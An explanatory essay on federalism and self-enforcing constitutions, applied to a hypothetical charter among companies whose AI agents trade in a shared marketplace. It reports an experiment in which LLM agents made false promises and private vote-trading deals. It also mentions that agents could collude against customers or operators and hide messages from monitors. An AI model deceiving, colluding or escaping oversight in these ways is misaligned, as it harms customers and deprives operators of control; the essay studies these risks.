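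As an illustration, the companies could let their center keep shared records, also hold deposits, or also run the software through which their agents trade. Suppose that *θ* would be 1.8, 2.4 or 3, and that leaving would cost a typical company 0.5, 2 or 5 units, payable to the center. A company with good alternatives would lose half as much by leaving, and one that depended heavily on the marketplace would lose twice as much. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the best return the center would keep paying, their monthly gains would be as follows:

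| What the center runs | Company with low exit cost | Typical company | Company with high exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Records and deposits | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Records, deposits and trading software | 1.03 | 0.35 | −1.00 |

Each type of company prefers a different charter. The typical company's preferred charter wins a majority vote, because neither the companies that want a weaker center nor those that want a stronger one can outvote the rest on their own. The most dependent company would refuse to join under the strongest charter, since it would pay one unit a month and receive nothing.

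In the middle row, the center also treats its members unequally. All the companies pay the same dues, but the center returns 0.81 units to the one that can leave easily and only 0.54 to the one that can't. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that small states may therefore subsidize the center more than large ones, if leaving is harder for them. In practice, the subsidy also depends on how states are represented. Rhode Island, for instance, has as many votes in the United States Senate as California.

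A center can discriminate like this only if it can give some members more benefits than others. A monitor that removes swindlers from the whole marketplace protects everyone about equally, but the center might still investigate some companies' complaints sooner than others'.

### Founding from below or from above

In all of these examples, independent members create the center. De Figueiredo and Weingast call this bottom-up federalism. In top-down federalism, an existing central government creates the members or gives them new powers, usually because it expects to benefit from decentralization.

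The only difference in the model is that the center chooses *z* itself. It wants more power than the members would grant, because higher exit costs let it keep more. In the example above, it keeps 0.28 units a month from a typical company under the middle charter and 0.55 under the strongest one.

If the center needs every member's consent, it can increase what it takes only until the member that would lose the most by leaving barely gains from joining. The member that would be easiest to exploit later therefore restrains the center at the start. For a given average loss from leaving, the center can take the most when every member would lose the same amount.

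De Figueiredo and Weingast's main example of founding from above is China after 1978. The central government let provinces and localities collect taxes, pass on an agreed amount and keep the rest, which gave them a reason to encourage growth. De Figueiredo and Weingast also suggest why China's leaders did not create a chamber like the American Senate to represent the provinces. It would have made cooperation more productive, but it would have reduced the center's share and limited what the Communist Party could do.

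It is doubtful that this was a federation. The center had delegated powers to the provinces and could take them back, and in 1994 it reclaimed a large part of the revenue. The provinces also had no real chance to refuse the original terms, so the model's limit on a founding center did not apply.

The same limit would be missing if the owner of a large marketplace wrote a charter for sellers who already depended on it. These sellers might accept terms they would have rejected before joining. Companies that want a say in the rules have more bargaining power before they move their business there.

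### A right to leave as a reason to join

A strong member that controls the center may threaten weaker ones. In *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) argue that an easy, lawful way to leave can persuade weak members to join.

In their model, two states can produce more together than apart. In each period, one holds the majority and proposes how to divide the output. The other can accept the proposal or refuse it, causing a deadlock in which both lose something.

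Suppose each state produces 10 units alone, the two produce 24 together, and a deadlock would cost each of them 3. The minority state would get 7 units in a deadlock, so the majority offers it 7 and keeps 17. If the stronger state holds the majority 80% of the time, the weaker one gets 9 units on average. That is less than the 10 it produces alone, so it refuses to join. The stronger state can promise to be more generous, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once the union exists.

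Now suppose the minority state may also leave, losing one unit once if it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the majority has to offer it about 8.3 units to keep it from leaving. The weaker state now gets slightly more than 10 units on average, so both states gain from the union. In this example, the right to leave makes the union acceptable to the weaker state when the stronger state holds the majority between 70% and 87.5% of the time. Below 70%, the weaker state would join anyway, and above 87.5% it would not join even with the right to leave.

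Yet few federal constitutions contain such a right. Leventoglu and colleagues found explicit provisions for secession in only four national constitutions: those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By contrast, 60% of the 142 international agreements in a study they cite had an exit clause. They suggest that potential members may doubt that a federation would let them leave, so unions that depend on easy exit may never form. Many federations also began when a dominant power granted some autonomy to its regions, and such a power has little reason to let them go.

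Burma is one of the exceptions. Its smaller ethnic groups insisted on a right to secede before they would join a union with the much larger Burman population, and the 1947 constitution included one. This supports the claim that such a right can help a federation form. The right did not make the federation last, however, and in 1962 the army seized power and set the constitution aside.

For companies that run agents, treaties may be the better comparison. The companies are independent when they negotiate, and a marketplace can hardly use military force against one that leaves. A small company could reasonably refuse to join a union with a much larger one unless it can leave easily.

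### Five agents and a manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested what happens when AI agents have a manager with power over the others. They ran the tests in June 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, most of which were already old.

In the Hierarchical Game, five agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The software multiplies the total contribution by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the agents. One agent is the manager, who sees what everyone contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent comes out of the manager's own earnings and either takes three tokens from another agent's earnings or adds three to them. In most versions, the agents elect a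 manager every five rounds. Every agent is instructed to maximize its own total earnings.

An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6. The manager always detects this, so *q* is 1 in de Figueiredo and Weingast's terms, and the fine must exceed 13.6 to deter it. With its punishment budget, the manager can take 30 tokens from one shirker or 15 from each of two, and either fine is large enough. With three shirkers, it can take only 10 from each, which is too little. The manager can therefore deter shirking in a mostly cooperative group, but it cannot force a group of shirkers to contribute.

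Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperating in any round in which it contributes anything. Without a manager or messages between agents, groups of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated at least 96% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100%. But agents in the groups with a manager could also message each other, and messages alone explain most of the change.

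| Model | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Small differences in these results mean little. Seyedin and colleagues ran the version with no messages and no manager in two experiments. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek's rates were 64% and 97%.

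Groups that mixed five of the six models give better evidence that a manager helps, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the mixture that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%. In the groups without a manager that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models were contributing almost nothing by the last round.

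Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can cope with one shirker but not two. Four copies of Claude kept one copy of Qwen cooperating 99.5% of the time. But the mixture without Grok, which also had only one habitual shirker, cooperated just 85.5% of the time. How well a group copes seems to depend on the other members as well as on the number of shirkers.

The manager made Qwen more cooperative in these mixed groups, but not honest. In groups of its own copies with a manager, between 13% and 33% of Qwen's promises were false. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as false if the contribution differed from it by more than five tokens or a quarter of the promised amount. About 21% of Qwen's promises were false when everyone could see the punishments, and almost the same share were false when the manager punished anonymously. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok made no false promises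 when punishments were public, but between 2% and 4.3% of their promises were false when punishments were anonymous.

When Seyedin and colleagues put one model in charge of four copies of another, none of the managers punished or rewarded anyone. The Qwen copies still cooperated at least 91% of the time when Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed them. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to keep them cooperating, or they may have responded to what the manager told them. The choice of manager more clearly affected how much the agents contributed. Claude's copies contributed an average of 19.9 tokens under Grok and 10 under Qwen, although they counted as fully cooperative both times.

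### Paying and replacing the manager

In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the center needs an income to stay honest, but a well-paid post also gives agents a reason to compete for it. In Seyedin and colleagues' study, when the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen privately offered deals, making 20 and 12 offers per 100 agent turns. When the manager received five extra tokens per round, they made 23.8 and 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had offered none before, now made between 1.4 and 7.2, while GPT-4o made none in either case. Where the researchers could trace a deal from vote to reward, both sides kept it only 18% of the time.

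Not all of these offers were corrupt. Some of Seyedin and colleagues' example messages only propose that both agents contribute the same amount. Also, nobody checked the automatic classification against human judgment. Still, offers became more frequent once the post was paid, which fits the idea that agents were campaigning for it.

Elections rarely replaced the manager. In groups whose agents all ran the same model, this happened in none of 27 elections. In mixed groups it happened in four of 48, and each time the post passed between Claude and Grok. The manager's opponents usually split their votes among several candidates, so the manager could win without a majority. Seyedin and colleagues treat this as a failure of elections, but most of these groups were cooperating almost fully and may have had no reason to want a change, which makes that reading less convincing.

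The game also gave managers little opportunity to exploit agents. Managers could not take tokens from the common pool, and every punishment cost them some of their own earnings. Agents could not leave. So the experiment tests whether a center can stop shirking, but not whether agents would resist one that took too much. A version in which the manager decides how much of the pool to return, and agents can pay a fee to leave, could test the model's main prediction that managers will return less when they receive the fee themselves than when nobody does.

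## How members act together to hold the center to its limits

A charter can specify the return below which every company should leave, but a company that protests alone may hurt only itself. If one of the ten companies withholds its dues, the center can suspend that company's agents and carry on with the money from the other nine, but it has no income if all ten withhold their dues at once. So a written limit restrains the center only if enough members resist a breach together, and each will resist only if it expects the others to join.

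*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models holding a ruler to limits as a coordination problem among citizens, using a game between a ruler and two groups.

### A ruler and two groups

The ruler moves first and can respect both groups, exploit one of them, or exploit both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance costs a group one unit, and it succeeds only if both groups join. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, ran this game as an experiment with the payoffs below. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, group A and group B, in that order. The payoffs for exploiting B mirror those for exploiting A.

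| The ruler's choice | Nobody resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A ruler who exploits A takes six units from it. Three are wasted, and the ruler gives one of the other three to B to keep B quiet.

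If they play only once, B stays passive, because it gets nine units that way and only seven if it helps A. Without B's help, A would lose another unit by resisting, so it stays passive too. The ruler then gets eight units instead of six, so exploitation is an equilibrium and restraint is not.

Restraint becomes possible when the game repeats. Suppose both groups resist any exploitation, but if either ever fails to, neither resists again and the ruler exploits both from then on. When the ruler exploits A, B can stay passive and get nine units now but two in every later period. Or it can resist and get seven now and eight later. Staying passive gains B two units today and costs it six in each later period, so B resists if

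6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which means *δ* ≥ 1/4

A ruler who expects both groups to resist would get nothing from exploiting either, and so respects both.

But exploitation is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If the ruler always exploits A, and B expects to remain the favorite, then B has no reason to give up its nine units and A has no reason to resist alone. The two outcomes differ only in what the players expect of each other.

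A charter can change those expectations by defining a breach in advance. Without a definition, a group that profits from the ruler's conduct can easily persuade itself that it is legitimate. If the charter prohibits taxes without parliament's consent, each group can recognize an illegal tax and expect the other to do the same. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, that people who punish offenders without a central enforcer need a shared scheme for what counts as punishable.

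Weingast's historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II weakened his Whig opponents while the Tories, who supported the crown, went along. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders of both parties backed the invasion that removed him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed acts a king could not commit, such as suspending laws or raising money without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about a great deal, but they now had a common list of royal acts to resist.

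### How people play the game

Weingast's solution depends on the groups remembering what happened earlier. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler remembers too, and can punish B for helping A by exploiting B next. In their experiment, 378 students in Australia and the United States played repeated versions of the game. In some sessions, the two players representing the groups could privately tell each other whether they planned to resist. The table shows how often leaders exploited someone after the first 20 rounds, and includes earlier sessions in which players met new partners every round.

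| Matching | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same partners, random end | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Repetition alone helped much less than it could in theory. In the games with a random end, the chance of another round was 7/8, far above the 1/4 needed for restraint, yet the leaders exploited someone almost as often as when they faced strangers.

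Messages helped players resist together under every kind of matching, and the favored player's message mattered most. Both players resisted less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced an intention to resist, compared with 48% to 70% of the time when both announced it.

Players had reason to fear retaliation. Among the eight-round games where exploitation persisted, there were nine in which only the favored player resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader targeted that player afterward. Cason and Mui then reshuffled the players' labels every round so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8% of exploitation attempts.

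These results may carry over to companies, where several people usually decide together. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of resistance and exploitation whether each player was an individual or a group.

The players had no charter, so the experiment does not test whether defining a breach in advance helps. But they always saw exactly what the leader had done and still usually failed to resist together, so a complete public record was not enough.

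### Three conditions, and the American exception

Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, extend this reasoning to whole constitutions. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes their three conditions. A constitution must limit what the government can do, because people who could lose everything when their opponents take power have reason to support a coup. Citizens must agree on what counts as a breach. The constitution must also be able to adapt to shocks such as new technology or population change while still meeting the other two conditions.

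The Articles of Confederation, America's first constitution, failed to adapt. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, emphasize that every state legislature had to approve an amendment. When Congress asked to levy a 5% duty on imports, Rhode Island blocked it. The constitution of 1787 dropped the unanimity rule. It also gave the states less to fear by limiting their capacity to threaten each other militarily and protecting their territory against separatists.

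Mittal and Weingast think this constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The exception fits their conditions, because slaveholders had so much to lose from a hostile Congress that they wanted more than a written promise. For decades, equal numbers of slave and free states gave the South enough votes in the Senate to block laws against slavery. California's admission as a free state in 1850 ended that balance, and 11 Southern states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860.

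Mittal and colleagues nevertheless deny that the Civil War was a constitutional failure as such, and attribute the war to two incompatible visions of the Union. This defense is weak because agreement on the limits of government is one of the theory's own conditions. A war over incompatible visions of the Union should count as a failure to meet that condition.

According to Mittal and Weingast, self-enforcing democracy returned after the Compromise of 1877, but only for white men. The federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South, and Southern states later took the vote from most Black men. In Weingast's game, this looks more like the exploitation equilibrium than restraint, because white Northerners stayed passive while state governments exploited Black Southerners.

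*An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) describes a charter of 1201 in which King John confirmed the right of England's Jews to own property and move freely. Edward I expelled them in 1290. The charter benefited only a small community, so no powerful group had a reason to defend it. A small company in a marketplace has the same problem if the rules that protect it don't benefit the larger members.

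### Coordination or contract

Economists in the tradition of James Buchanan see a constitution as a contract in which people accept limits because each of them expects to gain from the exchange. Russell Hardin rejected this view in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) because a constitution, unlike an ordinary contract, has no outside enforcer, and later generations never signed it. He thought a constitution works more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once people expect each other to follow it, nobody gains by departing from it alone. Peter Ordeshook defended a similar account in *Constitutional Stability* (1992). Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* traces political institutions to the selection of one equilibrium among several.

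If a charter is a contract, members should abandon it once they would be better off without it. If it is a means of coordination, they may keep following rules that nobody would choose today, because no member can change them alone.

Weingast's game contains both kinds of problem. When the ruler exploits both groups, they only need to coordinate. With the payoffs above, a group should resist if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will. When the ruler exploits only A, B loses in that period by helping A resist, whatever A does. Agreeing that the ruler has broken the charter doesn't change this. B needs to expect something in return, such as A's help when the ruler turns on B. A definition of a breach may therefore be enough to restrain a center that exploits every member, but not one that exploits only some.

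Leeson and Suarez combine the two accounts, requiring both clear public limits and a bargain that leaves the ruler better off keeping it than fighting. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives one reason a ruler would agree to limits. A leader who can cheat past supporters will struggle to recruit new ones. The leader makes promises to supporters credible by organizing them into a court that could depose the leader for cheating them. A marketplace owner that wants companies to invest in its software might accept joint oversight for the same reason.

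### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, estimate that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. Of the 792 they found in independent states from 1789 to 2006, 192 were still in force. They count a constitution as having ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure.

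*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) gives a half-life of 16 years, but it counts only democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, which probably explains the difference. In an abstract on PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, Mittal and Weingast themselves attribute the 16-year figure for democracies to research by Elkins and colleagues. Law & Liberty quotes a figure of eight years, but this is how often the median country faces violent political change, whether or not its constitution survives.

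If every constitution had a half-life of 16 years, only about one in 29,000 would last as long as the American constitution has. Some constitutions must therefore face much lower risks than others. Elkins and colleagues found that wars and other crises shorten a constitution's life, while a legitimate founding process and a flexible amendment procedure extend it. The finding about amendment supports Mittal and Weingast's adaptation condition.

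How long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of whether it restrains anyone. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, stayed in force with amendments after the country became democratic.

### What the theory predicts

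This kind of theory can easily explain after the fact why a constitution lasted or failed, because we can infer from the outcome whether its limits were clear and its defenders trusted each other.

Magna Carta is a better comparison than most because it failed and then succeeded in the same country. King John broke the 1215 charter within 90 days, but the reissued versions, ending with that of 1225, held. Leeson and Suarez argue that only the reissued charter met the conditions for enforcing itself. Their argument fits one well-known change, the removal of a clause that let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke the charter. But John had died in 1216, and a council was governing England because his son, Henry III, was a child. The king's youth may explain the success just as well.

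Grossman (2003), in *Distributional Disputes and Civil Conflict*, makes predictions that researchers could test in advance. In the model, two groups repeatedly dispute how to divide some wealth. They can either hold a contest under a constitution, such as an election, or fight. The table applies Grossman's formulas to a dispute over 100 units, where fighting costs each side 20, and shows how patient the groups must be for a constitution to hold.

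| Situation | Lowest discount factor if the winner takes everything | Lowest discount factor with limits on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each side would win half of the fights | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| One side would win 90% of the fights | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Even sides, but 200 units at stake | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The model implies that constitutions should fail more often where one side would easily win a fight, or where the losses from fighting would be small compared with the stakes. Limits on the winner help in all three situations, as Mittal and Weingast's first condition suggests. *Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman 2002) applies these ideas to the Southern secession of 1861 and the Nazi seizure of power in 1933, but two known failures do not test them. A proper test would rate many countries on these measures before checking which constitutions survived.

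In Weingast's game, both restraint and exploitation are equilibria when the discount factor is above 1/4, so observing either one cannot refute the model. The model also predicts that self-interested players who meet only once will not resist together, and that messages will not change this. In Cason and Mui's sessions with new partners every round, leaders usually did exploit someone, but they did so less often when messages were allowed. Cason and Mui's explanation is that some people will give up money to stop a leader they consider unfair.

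### Shared logs and joint resistance among agents

Companies that run agents could write some limits so precisely that software can check them. Suppose the charter requires the center to return at least 0.8 units a month to each of the ten companies, and every company keeps its own copy of a shared payment log. If the log shows that the center returned less to any company, all ten companies' dues go into a separate account until an arbitrator decides the case.

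This trigger would make a breach *common knowledge*: every company would know about it, know that the others know, and so on. More importantly, it would automatically stop every company's dues, so even a company that the center favors could not stay passive. The human experiment suggests that this automatic response matters more than the record, since the players there saw every breach but usually failed to resist together. The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues suggest the same for AI agents, which used records of past conduct poorly but did well with contracts that software carried out. However, those contracts bound the players and not an authority above them, so it is an inference that a trigger would restrain a center.

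If the trigger checked only the average return, the center could give eight companies 0.9 units and two companies 0.4, which averages exactly 0.8. Some kinds of favoritism, such as investigating one company's complaints less thoroughly than another's, would also be hard for software to detect.

When it takes judgment to tell whether the center has broken the charter, companies might ask their agents to decide. Agents built on the same model may read the charter the same way, which would help them act together, but they may also make the same mistakes. The table compares ten agents that err independently with ten that always reach the same verdict, assuming each agent judges correctly 90% of the time.

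| Outcome | Independent agents | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| All ten recognize a real breach | 35% | 90% |
| At least eight recognize a real breach | 93% | 90% |
| At least eight see a breach that did not happen | Less than 0.0001% | 10% |

Identical agents have a large advantage only if resistance must be unanimous. If eight of the ten votes are enough, independent agents recognize real breaches slightly more often and almost never raise a joint false alarm. Real agents would fall somewhere between identical and independent, but these results are a reason for the charter to require fewer than ten votes and for companies to use different models.

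Agents that coordinate easily against the center could also coordinate against customers or their own operators. Reid and colleagues list hidden messages between agents as one way groups of agents could escape monitoring. It would be safer if agents reported suspected breaches and people at the companies decided whether to resist. That would be slower and would bring back the temptation to stay passive.

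A center that controls the log could delete the evidence of its own breaches. If it also runs the channel members use to talk, it could block or read their messages. In a related experiment with people, leaders who could see the players' messages used them to choose whom to exploit. Cason and Mui note that rulers have an incentive to make such communication visible, and give the example of China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names. Members could protect themselves by keeping their own copies of the log and a channel that the center doesn't run.

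Reid and colleagues leave aside cases in which the people responsible for agents break the agreed rules. A log designed only to keep agents honest might therefore record too much about the members and too little about the center. The log should let everyone see what the center does without revealing to the center which company objected first. The companies could vote in secret through an independent arbitrator, who would announce an objection only once eight of them had joined it.

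## Competition between members as a restraint on government

Joint resistance restrains a central government only if enough members act together. Competition between members restrains governments without such coordination, because a firm or family leaves a badly run province for its own benefit.

Governments need restraint because a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it. An investor who expects to lose a factory, or most of its profits, will not build it, and the state then has less to tax. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that what he called *market-preserving federalism* had helped England, the United States and China overcome this problem. Qian and Weingast (1997), in *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives*, added that the state must be unable to bail out failures, since people who expect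 a rescue take less care.

### The five conditions

Many federations have weak economies, so dividing powers is not enough by itself to produce a strong one. *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (Weingast 2007), a survey of research on how federations tax and spend, lists five conditions. One is a *hard budget constraint*, meaning that a government bears its own losses and cannot count on a bailout or endless loans.

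| Condition | What it prevents | What happens if it alone is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchy of governments with defined powers | Two governments claiming the same power | Both may tax the same businesses, at a combined rate that neither would choose |
| Members' authority over their own economies | A single policy for places with different needs | Members have little to compete with and cannot try out new policies |
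| A common market | Barriers against goods, capital and workers from other members | Each member can exploit the firms and workers behind its barriers |
| Hard budget constraints | Members passing their losses on to others | Members overspend and prop up failing firms |
| A lasting division of authority | The center taking back the members' powers | The center can threaten any member that acts independently |

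All federations meet the first condition to some degree, but the division can be unclear. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the center and the regions in Russia after communism often competed to tax the same things, and the regions hid revenue from Moscow.

The third and fifth conditions are hard to combine. A center needs power over its members to stop them from setting up trade barriers, but it must not be able to use that power to take over their other responsibilities. In the United States, the Supreme Court did much to keep trade open between states by striking down state laws that restricted it.

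### How movement punishes a bad government

An invented example shows how competition works. Ten provinces each have 100 units of taxable business. Part of the tax pays for roads and courts that businesses want, and nobody leaves because of that part. The rest, *t* percentage points, pays for things that businesses don't value, such as jobs for the governor's relatives. For every point by which a province's *t* exceeds its neighbors' level, *u*, a share *s* of its business moves away. The province therefore collects this many units for the governor's purposes:

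*t* × (1 − *s*(*t* − *u*))

If every governor tries to collect as much as possible, each province ends up wasting *t* = 1/*s* points, where *s* is the share of its business that leaves for each extra point. That comes to 50 points when 2% leaves and 20 points when 5% leaves. In the second case, a governor who raised the figure from 20 to 30 would lose half the province's business and collect 15 units instead of 20.

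Costly regulation has the same effect as a wasteful tax. It can hurt a province even if its firms stay, because they lose sales to competitors elsewhere that don't bear the cost. Trade barriers and restrictions on migration weaken the pressure on governments from both departures and lost sales.

Competition also protects some people much better than others. A company can choose where to build a mine but cannot move it afterwards. If a governor can set a separate tax rate for each business, a business that loses 10% of its activity for each extra percentage point of tax would pay 10 points of wasted tax, while one that loses only 2% would pay 50.

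### England, the United States and China

In eighteenth-century England, local magistrates enforced most economic regulation. According to Weingast, established towns often restricted who could practice a trade, so many new manufacturers settled elsewhere. Magistrates there had reason to leave them alone, because new jobs reduced the cost of supporting the poor.

Yet Parliament could have overruled the magistrates, so England was a unitary state by Riker's criteria. This weakens a broader claim in Weingast's survey, that for the last three centuries the richest nation has almost always been federal. His examples are the Dutch Republic, England and the United States. The Dutch Republic was closer to a confederation, so only the United States is a clear case.

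American states controlled their own economies, raised nearly all their own revenue and could not block trade with each other. This changed their policies, including on banking. In 1800 most states limited the number of banks and shared in the resulting profits. Massachusetts owned much of one large bank and taxed several smaller ones. The taxes brought in more than the dividends, so the state sold its stake and let more banks open. Cheaper finance then gave Boston's merchants an advantage over those in other states.

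Competition between members does little for people who cannot leave. In the same country, slaveholders held nearly four million people in slavery in 1860. Those people could not move to a state that would treat them better, so Southern states had no need to compete for them.

*Federalism, Chinese Style*, a 1994 working paper by Weingast, Qian and Montinola, compares neighboring prefectures in two Chinese provinces, Guangdong and Hunan. Guangdong freed many prices in 1980, and goods began to flow there from the Hunan prefecture, where prices were lower. The Hunan prefecture set up tax offices on the border to stop the outflow, but it fell behind its neighbor. In 1988 it adopted some of Guangdong's reforms and withdrew the tax offices. Trade boomed, and the prefecture collected more tax from it than the border offices had ever brought in.

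Weingast and colleagues also argue that the provinces had become too strong for the center to reverse the reforms. After the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, Premier Li Peng tried to take back control of investment and finance. The governor of Guangdong refused, and many other governors followed. But the provinces' protection did not last, and the center reclaimed a large part of the revenue in 1994. The economy continued to grow quickly anyway, which suggests that the earlier revenue arrangements were not essential to growth.

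### How other federations fall short

A government has less reason to foster growth if it must share the resulting revenue. Suppose a center pools all taxes and divides them equally among *n* provinces. A province that builds a port and generates one more unit of tax pays for the whole port but receives only 1/*n* of that unit. With Argentina's 23 provinces, it would get about 4%. Weingast's survey compares the shares that members actually kept:

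| Members and period | Share of additional revenue kept | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| American states, nineteenth century | About 100% | High |
| Chinese provinces, 1980s and early 1990s | 89% | High |
| Mexican states, 1980–1995 | 23% in 1995 | Low |
| Indian states, 1950–1990 | 20–30% | Low |
| Russian cities, 1990s | 10% | Low |

The pattern fits the theory, but five cases that differ in so many other ways cannot show that the theory is true. Weingast doubts that this one variable explains long-term growth.

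A center can improve a province's incentive to grow without giving up revenue. Suppose a province generates 110 units of revenue. The center gets 82.5 units whether it takes 75% of everything or takes 80% of the first 100 units and 25% of the rest. But the province keeps only a quarter of any further growth under the first rule, compared with three quarters under the second. The danger is that the center will raise the threshold once the province has grown.

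India also lacked other conditions until the 1990s. The central government made most economic decisions, restricted some trade between states, and took over state governments, partly to weaken opposition parties. Growth rose after it loosened its control, although India was also opening to foreign trade at the time. Weingast says that India's states at least faced hard budgets, but this is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the survey that states with larger deficits had long received larger transfers.

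Mexico's weakest point was the division of authority. The president could remove state governors, and Carlos Salinas removed more than half of them between 1988 and 1994. Argentina's main failing was its soft budgets.

### Do officials want growth?

Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman question the theory in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997). In a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, they warn that more decentralization may make an economy less efficient. They object that local officials may care about things other than growth, that mobile firms can extract favors by threatening to leave, and that the theory does not explain who maintains the conditions it depends on.

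*The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast 2003) describes how Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held power for 70 years by withholding money from places that voted against it. Suppose a town would gain three units from an opposition government but lose five units of central funds. It votes for the PRI, even though it would prefer the opposition. Many towns voting together could remove the PRI, but one town acting alone would only lose its funds. The party therefore had reason to limit towns' own revenue. Its hold weakened in the 1990s, partly because trade with the United States gave some towns another source of income.

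Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, model a local government that can foster growth or protect old firms and corrupt officials. Growth would bring in extra revenue *y*, of which the local government keeps a share *a*. Blocking growth is worth *b* to it, for instance in bribes. The ratio *p* compares its chance of staying in power if it fosters growth with its chance if it doesn't. It chooses growth if

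*p* × *a* × *y* > *b*

If *y* is 100, *b* is 40 and *p* is 1, a government that keeps 80% of the revenue chooses growth, and one that keeps 10% does not. But even the government that keeps 80% won't choose growth if doing so more than halves its chance of staying in power.

Blanchard and Shleifer think the main difference between China and Russia was how much power the center had over regional governors. The Chinese Communist Party promoted governors whose regions grew and disciplined those who obstructed growth. Russian governors faced elections that Moscow could barely influence, and old firms often had more influence over them than Moscow did. If Blanchard and Shleifer are right, China's success depended on the center's power over its members as well as on competition between them.

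This creates a problem for the fifth condition. Weingast counts the Mexican president's power to dismiss governors as a defect, while Blanchard and Shleifer see a similar power as a reason for China's success. The likely explanation is that the PRI used the power to reward loyalty and the Chinese party used it to reward growth. We cannot predict from the five conditions whether a center will want loyalty or growth.

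In his 2007 survey, Weingast partly answers the criticisms. He now assumes only that officials want revenue, which helps them pursue whatever goals they have, rather than growth for its own sake. He also argues that a government that grants one firm a monopoly puts the other firms in its territory at a disadvantage. That limits some favors, but it does not stop a mobile firm from negotiating a lower tax than its neighbors pay.

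The survey acknowledges that researchers know too little about who maintains the conditions. It points to political parties in which neither national nor local leaders dominate, but the origin of such parties then needs explaining too. The models of joint resistance partly explain how the fifth condition is maintained, because all members lose if the center takes their powers. They explain hard budgets less well, because each member would like the center to make an exception for it.

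### Bailouts

If ten members split the cost of every rescue equally, a member that overspends by ten units pays only one, so it will spend ten units on something worth only two. All ten members have this incentive, and together they can spend far more than they would if each paid its own bills.

Weingast blames this kind of spending for hyperinflation in Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s, where provincial and state governments could pass their debts on to the national government. Both national governments also ran large deficits, so provincial and state spending was only part of the cause.

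In 1989 about three million Chinese township and village firms went bankrupt or were taken over, while the state rescued almost all of its own loss-making firms. Weingast and colleagues take this as evidence that townships faced hard budgets. However, the government was also discriminating against township firms at the time, so not all the failures were due to bad management.

A center can make its refusal to rescue members believable by letting them fail. The American federal government took over the states' debts in 1790, which gave lenders reason to expect it would do so again. When eight states defaulted in the early 1840s, Congress refused to help, and several states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

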